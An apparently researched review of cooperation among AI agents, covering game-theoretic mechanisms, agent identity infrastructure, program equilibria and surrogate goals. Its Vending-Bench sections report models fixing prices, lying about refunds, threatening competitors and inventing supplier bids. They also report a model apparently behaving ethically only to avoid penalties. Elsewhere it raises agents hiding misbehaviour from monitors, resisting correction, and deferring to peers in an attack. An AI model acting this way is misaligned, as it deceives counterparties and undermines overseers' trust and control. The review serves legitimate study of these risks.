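*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) summarises earlier studies of moral fine-tuning, which found that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. This is consistent with the calculation for κ. Both kinds of fine-tuning could avoid this problem by teaching the model to treat cooperators and defectors differently, as the deontological example does.

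It is less clear whether moral fine-tuning carries over to new situations. Tennant and colleagues found that their models applied what they had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* argues that this is weak evidence of a general moral disposition, because the training was long and the test games were close to the training games. It also points out that the training rewarded only the final choice. A model could learn to pick the cooperative option in a table of payoffs without learning to recognise a dilemma in a practical situation, such as one involving a slow server or an unpaid refund. Tests with unfamiliar partners and stories, such as Melting Pot and the Concordia contest, are better suited to measuring whether the training carries over.

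### What commercial training rewards

AI companies mostly train agents to finish tasks, and any effect on cooperation is incidental. In his article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson distinguishes three ways companies might train agents together. He writes that public information so far shows only the training of subagents, which work for a coordinating agent, but he expects more complex forms because companies want agents to handle larger tasks.

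In fully cooperative training, all the agents share a reward. OpenAI believes that this kind of training helped lead its agents to defer to one another in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue partly because of "peers doing it". Shared rewards also encourage agents to write terse messages, which Anderson warns may be harder for people to read.

In relative-performance training, agents work on the same task but earn rewards according to how much each one contributed. An agent can then gain by claiming credit for others' work or by hiding its own methods so nobody copies them. Suppose two agents each produce work worth 10. If one hides a useful tool, its apparent contribution rises to 12 and the other's work falls to 6. The team's output drops from 20 to 18, or lower if the 12 is exaggerated, but the agent that hid the tool earns the larger reward.

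Competitive training, in which agents try to make money at each other's expense, rewards threats and deception when they work. It may also teach an agent to resist manipulation, which is useful in a real market. Anderson worries that such an agent could protect its current goal so strongly that it also resists correction by people. Even if another model watches for bad behaviour, the agents still earn more by misbehaving and may learn to hide it.

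### Claude's vending machines

The best-documented commercial case comes from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

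Anthropic traced part of this to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misaligned behaviour in Vending-Bench. The new model also made less money, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

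Anderson overstates the effect of this change in writing that the lies, cartels and threats disappeared. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 about refunds and no attempts to gain power over competitors. But the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. In one run, its reasoning included the possibility that someone might report it for collusion, but it went ahead and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent.

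Andon Labs found Opus 4.8 easier to exploit than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In the Arena, it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The missing training may not explain all of this. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of earlier events more often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The two models may also differ in other ways, and Anthropic's explanation is not based on a controlled experiment that outsiders can check. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports a similar pattern elsewhere. The model was more honest than Opus 4.7 when working as an agent,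 but somewhat easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in material it reads.

Piche and colleagues' agents showed the same trade-off on a small scale. Advantage Alignment avoided most of it by teaching the agent to respond to its partner's actions. Anthropic said it was working on training to improve Claude's business skills while keeping it ethical.

Results from later models suggest this is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks after the Opus 4.8 results, calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 set a new profit record while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Neither report shows whether Anthropic had brought back the training it removed.

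All of this happened in a simulation, and the models often recognised that. A model that treats the business as a game may see lying to a supplier as no worse than bluffing at cards. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse unethical actions to avoid being penalised, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only when it expects to be penalised for misbehaving could act differently in an unmonitored market.

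Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. The audit covers behaviour such as misleading users or helping them do harm. Despite this result, Opus 5 cheated its suppliers and competitors in the simulated market.

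## Which rules and institutions make cooperation pay for AI agents?

Training can make an agent more cooperative, but its principal may still prefer one that takes more. Another approach, called a cooperation mechanism, changes the game rather than the agents, so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating. The fine for flooding Ana's and Ben's server is a simple example, though it requires an operator with power over both agents.

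In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four other mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. None of them removes any of the agents' original moves or adds outside money.

### Four ways to change the server game

Repetition works through retaliation. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same two agents meet again. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. The agents play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so if both cooperate throughout, Ana expects 2/(1 − δ). If her agent defects at the start, she gets 3 in that round and 1 in each later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever

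2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is 0.8, the agents play five rounds on average, and Ana expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. If the agents knew which round was the last, both would defect in it. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

With reputation, Ana's agent meets a new partner each time, and each partner can see how it has behaved before. If everyone defects against an agent that has ever cheated, the calculation is the same as for repetition, so δ must again be at least 1/2. But records can mislead. Suppose Ben's agent cheats Carla's, and Ana's agent later punishes Ben's by defecting. Ana's agent now has a defection on its record too, and its next partner can tell that the defection was deserved only by looking up what Ben's agent did to Carla's.

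In mediation, an agent can delegate its decision to a third party, the mediator, whose rule everyone knows in advance. In this example, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows Ana's payoff.

| | Ben's agent delegates | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana's agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
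| **Ana's agent cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ana's agent defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for Ana than defecting, and it is better if Ben's agent delegates too.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator an amount *t*. If the other agent cooperates, Ana gets 3 − *t* by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, she gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When *t* is above 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. With a payment of 1.5, both agents cooperate and no money changes hands. But both must first accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that payments each side can promise on its own do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

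### Good and bad equilibria

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can make any outcome an equilibrium if every player prefers it to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation on the server is one such outcome. For repetition and reputation, another round must also be likely enough. The threats that sustain the equilibrium are credible because carrying them out is in the interest of the agents that make them. For reputation, ensuring this credibility requires records that also cover an agent's past partners, and their partners in turn.

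The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but agents may not reach it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In a repeated game, Ana's agent can't gain by cooperating if Ben's always defects. With a mediator, if Ben's agent ignores it and defects, Ana gets 1 whether her agent delegates or defects. With a contract, her agent's acceptance has no effect if his rejects it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models reach the good equilibrium.

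### How language models used the mechanisms

CoopEval includes the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the server game, and three other dilemmas. One is a three-player public goods game in which each point contributed returns half a point to every player. Another is a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but if the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

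The fourth game is the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. A player who names $4 against $5 therefore earns $6. Each player has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, counting Gemini with and without reasoning as two models, for a total of six. Newer models have since succeeded all of them. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models, game and mechanism three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the versions with several rounds, the chance of another round was 0.8 and the models saw the previous three rounds.

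For mediation and contracts, every model first proposed a rule or a contract. The models then voted for the proposals they approved of, and each decided whether to use the winning proposal.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what the models would earn if all defected and 1 is what they would earn if all cooperated. The last column shows what happened when models that earned more became more common.

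| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' histories | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All the mechanisms raised payoffs, but their ranking is less certain. Tewolde and colleagues put the margin of error at 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation, so the order of those two could be reversed. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so results for single pairs of models mean little, and they rely on the totals.

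*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later post by Tewolde, suggests that contracts and mediation did better because a model can easily see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, the model only has to decide whether to delegate. Even so, GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

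The models were mostly good at writing the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, as would 94 per cent in the public goods game. One sound proposal is enough if the other models vote for it, so a weak model can benefit from a contract that a stronger one wrote.

The average score under contracts was 0.80, but models varied widely. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Universal cooperation maximizes the players' total payoff in each of these games, so a model can score above 1 only if other players get less than they would if everyone cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

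Reputation did worst. Oddly, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. Adding the histories of past partners lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23. In theory, those histories help an agent tell punishment from cheating, but they may have distracted the models. Tewolde adds that the agents had no way to agree on what a record should count for, and that a better design might help. CoopEval tests only one or two versions of each mechanism, so its ranking doesn't show that reputation is a poor mechanism in general.

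### Why selection helps

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with equal shares of each model and increasing the shares of models that earned more over 1,000 steps. This imitates principals who switch to whichever agent does best.

In the server game, a mediator reverses the direction of selection. Let a fraction *x* of agents delegate and the rest defect. A delegator earns 2 when it meets another delegator and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + *x*. A defector always earns 1, so delegators spread however rare they are at first. Without the mediator, cooperators average 2*x* and defectors 1 + 2*x*, so the cooperators die out.

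CoopEval's results follow this pattern. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and selection removed it. Under mediation, selection worked against GPT-4o because it often failed to delegate. It scored 0.24, while the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 agents all scored above 0.75. The average rose to 1 as agents that used the mediator badly became rare.

Repetition is less reliable. With δ at 0.8, an agent that cooperates until its partner defects earns 10 on average against its own kind and 4 against an agent that always defects. The constant defector earns 7 against the first type and 5 against its own kind. If *x* is the share of the first type, that type averages 4 + 6*x* and the defector averages 5 + 2*x*, so the first type spreads only if *x* is above 1/4. Below that, selection leads to the bad equilibrium that the theorem does not rule out. CoopEval's mix of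 models evidently contained enough agents that return cooperation, but another mix might not.

The simulation also changes only how common the six tested agents are. In a real market, companies would train new agents, some of which might learn to exploit the mechanism. Tewolde says the group is now studying whether cooperation survives stronger agents and whether the mechanisms also help agents collude against third parties.

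In early tests of another mechanism, Tewolde and his co-workers gave agents a score for how similar their decisions tended to be to their partner's. Agents generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. Whoever controls such a score could therefore get an agent to cooperate with a partner that will defect.

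### What someone has to provide

CoopEval's software gave every agent accurate records and carried out every contract, but outside the laboratory someone has to keep the records and enforce the contracts. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define agent infrastructure as systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact. They compare training an agent to teaching a driver, and infrastructure to the traffic lights and roundabouts that also make roads safer.

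Repetition needs the least, since Ana's agent only has to recognise Ben's agent when it returns and find out whether it flooded the server last time. Reputation also requires a record that strangers can consult and trust. Mediation needs a third party that can submit jobs for both agents and that neither principal suspects of favouring the other. The server's operator could do this. A contract needs someone to establish who flooded the server and make that party pay.

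Chan and colleagues propose several tools for identifying agents. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent, which has its own memory and user. Identity binding links that copy, or its actions, to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link can stay private until someone has good reason to ask for it. A certificate records a checked claim about an agent, for instance that a human reviews its purchases.

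A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

To secure a contract, agents could use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the parties have met their obligations. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, can do the same without a person. Ana and Ben could each deposit 1.5 points' worth of money and use the server's log to determine who gets it back. This works because the log is digital, whereas a smart contract about a building's condition would need a trustworthy source of data on the building.

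Software would also enforce a price-fixing agreement that a court would refuse to enforce. Chan and colleagues note that if the commitment is built into the agent itself, the user can escape it by switching the agent off.

### Starting again under a new name

A basic objection to relying on reputation is that agents built on language models are easy to replace. Ben's agent may consist of a widely used model, some instructions and a file of memories. He can delete the file, start a fresh copy or run a thousand copies at once. If the others refuse to deal with one copy, he can switch to another, so there seems to be no fixed agent for a reputation to belong to.

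The strength of this objection depends on *k*, the number of points an agent must give up to get a new identity. Suppose that agents in the server game meet new partners each round, that δ is 0.8, and that an agent can take a new identity after defecting. Defecting gains the agent one extra point now but loses it 0.8*k* points on average, because it needs the new identity only if there is another round. Reputation therefore deters defection only if *k* is above 1.25.

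A marketplace can make starting again less attractive by making newcomers earn trust. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate in its first round while its partner defects. It gets nothing in that round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 0.8 × 10 = 8. An established agent that defects and starts again can expect 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, which is less than the 10 it would get by staying honest. The rule therefore discourages defection, but it also reduces every honest newcomer's expected total by 2.

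*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that a good reputation can itself tempt an agent to steal. In the paper's model, an agent's reputation consists of its score and the length of its record, and both bring in business. The more business an agent handles, the more it can steal at once before it disappears. An agent that handles $100 at a time has little to gain by disappearing, but after a year of good service it may be handling $10,000. Reputation keeps an agent honest only if the income it would lose by disappearing is worth more than what it could steal.

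Gatta and colleagues examine deposits as an additional safeguard. An agent puts up money in proportion to the business it handles and loses it if it cheats. The deposit reduces the temptation to cheat but makes honest work more expensive, and can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its service.

Attaching the reputation to the principal, which identity binding makes possible, is a better answer to the objection. Ben is the one who gains when his agent floods the server. If other agents refuse to deal with anything he runs, he loses business no matter how many copies of the agent he starts.

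But others also use an agent's record to predict what it will do, and binding helps less with that. If Ben changes to another model next week, his old agent's record may be little help in predicting what the new one will do. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that agents can also split into different versions or merge. They want identity systems to track an agent's ancestry as well as its owner.

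Identities that are easy to create can also corrupt the records. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many parties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent with four identities, three of which give the fourth good reviews. A buyer's agent then sees a seller that several others seem to recommend. Security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook.

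Fake identities are already a problem in one reputation system for AI agents. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025, sets up public registers of agents and their ratings on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can join without proving who they are. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that most of the registered identities are placeholders with no working agent behind them, and that manipulation through fake identities is widespread on all three blockchains examined. The study recommends tying each rating to a transaction that others can verify. This would make fake reviews more expensive, though a seller that buys from itself gets most of its money back.

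### What exists in 2026

An agent's owner can count on more of these requirements in some settings than in others. Reid and colleagues distinguish three. In the first, one organisation runs all the agents and can set whatever rules it likes. In the second, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

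A marketplace can supply most of what the four mechanisms require. It can admit only agents with a verified owner, keep a log that no participant can secretly alter, and have each firm sign the record of what its agents did. Reid and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, so that a principal can cancel a purchase its agent had no authority to make. The marketplace could also act as mediator, but it might not be neutral if it earns a commission on each sale.

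Reid and colleagues call the open internet's systems for identity and reputation "largely immature". An agent can defect and appear as a different agent next time. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody issues them to agents that people run on their own computers, and nobody can force those people to take part. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary. That is sensible for each company, but the same caution leads agents in a Stag Hunt to the worse equilibrium, where none of them cooperate.

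Payments are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. Since the bank knows who the cardholder is, the payment also links the agent to a person. For agents that pay with cryptocurrency, ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, defines a standard escrow. The client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or return it. This is an enforceable contract, but it depends on an honest and competent evaluator.

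*AI Identity* (2026) concluded in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, and no technical standard covers the whole process by which people and agents delegate authority to other agents.

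Hadfield and colleagues are less worried about liability. They argue that existing law on damages, property and companies can hold people responsible for what their agents do. If they are right, the more urgent problem is tracing an agent to someone a court can reach.

At a workshop in August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry worked out a proposal for doing this. The owner registers an agent with an independent registry, which issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Other parties can check that the identifier exists without learning who the owner is. For a risky transaction, they can ask the registry for more information, such as the limits of the agent's authority. If the agent causes harm, legal process can reveal the owner. The scheme needs no new law, and industry could start by adopting it voluntarily.

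This proposal supports accountability better than it supports reputation. In existing log-in systems, pairwise identifiers give a person a different identifier for each website, which stops the sites from combining their data. If agents' identifiers worked the same way, Ana could recognise Ben's agent when it came back to her, but she and Carla could not tell that the same agent had cheated them both. Repeated dealings would still encourage cooperation, but reputation would do so only if the registry itself linked the complaints.

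Some lawmakers want to go further and make agents legal persons, which can sue and be sued. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's congress is considering such a proposal and that Delaware introduced a similar one in July 2026. An agent that can be sued for breach of contract may find more willing partners. But the owner could shift liability onto the agent. If creating such a legal person is cheap, a cheat could also use it as one more disposable identity.

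In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action:

- Identify: standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave towards one another, including conflict and collusion.
- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI systems.
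- Report: ways to report incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

IDs, monitoring and reports would provide much of the information that repetition and reputation need. Liability would work like the payment in the contract. If flooding the server made Ben liable for the 2 points Ana loses, his agent would do better by cooperating, provided Ana could prove what happened and recover the money at little cost. Tewolde also suggests a "mechanism card" to help people who design such systems. It would list what a mechanism requires, what it guarantees in theory, and how it has performed and failed in tests.

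The memo's proposals are not binding, and someone still has to carry them out. The Cooperative AI Foundation presented them as a blueprint at an online seminar on 10 September 2026. Its announcement, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), describes a panel discussion on which tasks should fall to governments, industry, civil society and researchers. Fernández Ashman, the foundation's communications officer, argues in Tech Policy Press that Europe should go first, because Britain lacks regulation and the position in the United States is unclear.

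## What can agents gain from binding commitments and from reading each other's code?

Contracts and mediators depend on someone outside the game, but software agents may be able to cooperate without such help. An agent can show others the code that will make its decision, let them run it to see what it does, and hand the decision to a program it can no longer change. A person can promise to cooperate but can't let others inspect the reasoning behind the promise.

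### Programs that read each other

Suppose Ana and Ben each write a program to play a single round of the server game. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses whether to cooperate. Tennenholtz analysed games of this kind in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither principal could gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are one example, but suppose both principals submit this program:

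*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, and Ana and Ben get 2 each. If Ana submits any other program, Ben's defects and she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. Ana's agent can't switch to defecting while Ben's keeps cooperating, as it could in the ordinary game, because any change to her program changes what Ben's program reads. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to work by McAfee in 1984.

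The program is fragile, as Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If Ana adds a comment to her code, the two texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how her code runs. Two companies that write their agents separately would almost never produce identical code.

### Cooperation between different programs

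To fix this, Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that try to prove what the other program will do instead of comparing texts, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version that searches all proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, this program never cooperates with a defector, so nobody can exploit it.

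Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though it seems circular for each to cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. If a short enough proof of X exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so X is true. The proof system can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove "if X has a proof, X is true". By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of X therefore exists, and both programs cooperate. Critch showed that the argument still works when the programs can search only proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough.

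The same logic can lead to defection. Two copies of a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other will defect, a rule that sounds more generous, defect against each other. This happens because Löb's theorem now applies to the statement that both defect. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that this program cooperates with the more cautious one and gets defection in return. In the server game, its principal would get 0 and the other principal would get 3.

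Oesterheld's repair, in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), uses simulation instead of proof. If two programs each simulate the other and copy what it does, neither ever finishes, because every simulation starts another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating and copying the other program. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so if ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 levels long on average. The last level always cooperates, and every level above copies it.

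To see whether Ben can exploit this program, suppose his program cooperates with probability *q* against Ana's. Ana's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Ben's expected payoff in the server game is 1 plus twice that probability minus *q*, or

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*

Ben's expected payoff rises with *q* as long as ε is below one half, so he does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2. If his program always defects and ε is 0.05, he gets only 1.1. Ana then gets 0.95, slightly less than if her program had defected too. She accepts this loss to make sure the simulation ends.

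These programs can also do well when principals copy whichever program earns most. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including the proof-based one, and let programs that earned more become more common. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation. However, the researchers worked out mathematically what each pair of programs would do, because running the proof search is impractical.

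### Revealing a secret on conditions

The programs discussed so far share their code and have no other private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton have also studied conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other agent has committed to using it in an acceptable way.

This could help when a side would weaken itself by proving a claim. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, A doesn't know that B is strong enough to win 80 per cent of fights. Suppose B can prove its strength only by revealing its plan, which would cut its chance of winning to 60 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 40 to B instead of 60, and A could settle by offering just over 40. B therefore keeps its plan secret, and A may offer too little, which would lead to a fight.

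With conditional disclosure, A's program can bind itself to pay 65 for a valid proof of strength. B's program checks A's code for this commitment before revealing anything. Both sides then gain, as they would if B could prove its strength without revealing anything else.

### Replacing the outcome of a clash

Reading each other's code makes many agreements possible but doesn't determine which one the agents reach. In another program equilibrium of the server game, Ben's agent always cooperates while Ana's defects half the time. Ana gets 2.5 on average and Ben gets 1, but Ben can't do better by submitting a different program if Ana's program would then always defect. Ana and Ben therefore face a bargaining problem again, and they may bind their agents to incompatible demands.

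Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to limit the damage from conflict between agents without settling who should get what. These improvements leave no principal worse off, no matter how the agents would have played the original game.

In the Chicken version of the server game, a lone flooder gets 3 and the other agent gets 0, both get 2 if neither floods, and both get −1 if they both flood and the server crashes. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that if both agents choose to flood, they will pause all jobs for an hour instead. The pause is worth −0.2 to each principal, but Ana and Ben instruct their agents to treat it as if it were worth −1. The agents then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Neither principal can end up worse off than without the agreement, and they don't have to predict which agent would give way.

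The instruction to treat the pause as a crash is essential. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each floods half the time, and their principals get 1 on average. Replacing the crash with the pause raises this to 1.2 if the agents keep flooding half the time. But if they responded to the pause's actual payoff, each would flood five times out of six, and the average would fall to 0.33. A milder clash can therefore leave both principals worse off if it makes the agents more aggressive.

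DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a similar proposal, simulated conflict. Two sides bargain as if failure meant war, but if talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war. Like tossing a coin for an indivisible prize, this spares both sides the losses of fighting.

The idea can also help someone who designs the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a person who chooses which game two others will play. This person can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach in either.

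### Promises that others can check afterwards

Ana must be able to verify that Ben's agent treats the pause as a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that this seems to require examining closely how the agent makes decisions. They instead study commitments that others can check by watching what happens. Courts or a concern for reputation could then enforce these commitments.

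One tool is a token game, in which the players choose moves that have no effect of their own, for instance by writing them on paper and revealing them together. Beforehand, they agree what they will really do after each combination of these moves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its example, two players can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede in the original game, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff.

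| Token moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players really do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

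Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change which choice is best, so the players have no reason to play the token game differently. They end up at least as well off whatever they choose, and each loses 2 instead of 9 if they clash. This assumes that people or agents play two games with the same structure in the same way, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

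The method doesn't work for every game. In the Chicken version of the server game, mutual cooperation already gives Ana and Ben the highest possible total, 4, so a payoff of 2 has to stay at 2. If the new payoffs are *m* times the old ones plus a constant, a payoff of 3 becomes 2 + *m* and a payoff of 0 becomes 2 − 2*m*. Neither may fall below its old value, which requires *m* to be at least 1 for the first and at most 1 for the second. So *m* must be exactly 1, and the payoffs stay the same even with payments.

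For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on the token moves. They prove that this makes an improvement possible in nearly every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. They also found that, in randomly generated games, payments between players made safe improvements considerably more common and larger.

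### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. The principal makes an agent treat some harmless event as if it were as bad as a real harm, hoping that others will threaten the harmless event instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

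Take the attacker that demands 30 from a firm and can destroy data worth 50 to it, at a cost of 5 to itself. If the firm's agent treats the attacker burning 5 of its own money as a loss of 50, the attacker can threaten to do that instead and has the same chance of being paid. If the agent refuses one threat in ten and the attacker carries it out, the firm's average loss falls from 32 to 27, and the attacker still makes 26.5 on average. The firm gives in to extortion as often as before, but it avoids the damage when a threat fails.

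Unlike a commitment never to pay, a surrogate goal costs the attacker nothing, so the attacker has no reason to oppose it.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours, at some cost to itself, or to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would normally give in to the first.

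Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model on suitable responses did much better, as did splitting the task into three separate prompts. In the three-prompt method, the model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. It doesn't see the original in the last step because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

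A surrogate goal should also leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. An agent that really cared about preventing money from being burned might waste effort trying to stop an art project that burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, the three-prompt method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by more than 10 points when the models answered without reasoning first.

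The models date from 2023 and 2024, and without special instructions, even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. An agent that can fight back, such as by answering negative advertising with its own campaign, would need to work out what fighting back means when the threat is to burn money. No real attacker took part, so the experiment doesn't test whether an attacker would believe the agent has the surrogate goal.

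### When the other side has reason to object

If an attacker doubts that the surrogate goal is genuine, it will threaten the real target as before. The principal can offset some of this doubt by slightly reducing the attacker's loss from carrying out the surrogate threat, but a large reduction would invite more threats. If the attacker demands 30 and would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, it gains on average from threatening as long as the agent refuses less than 86 per cent of the time. If it would lose only 1, that threshold rises to 97 per cent.

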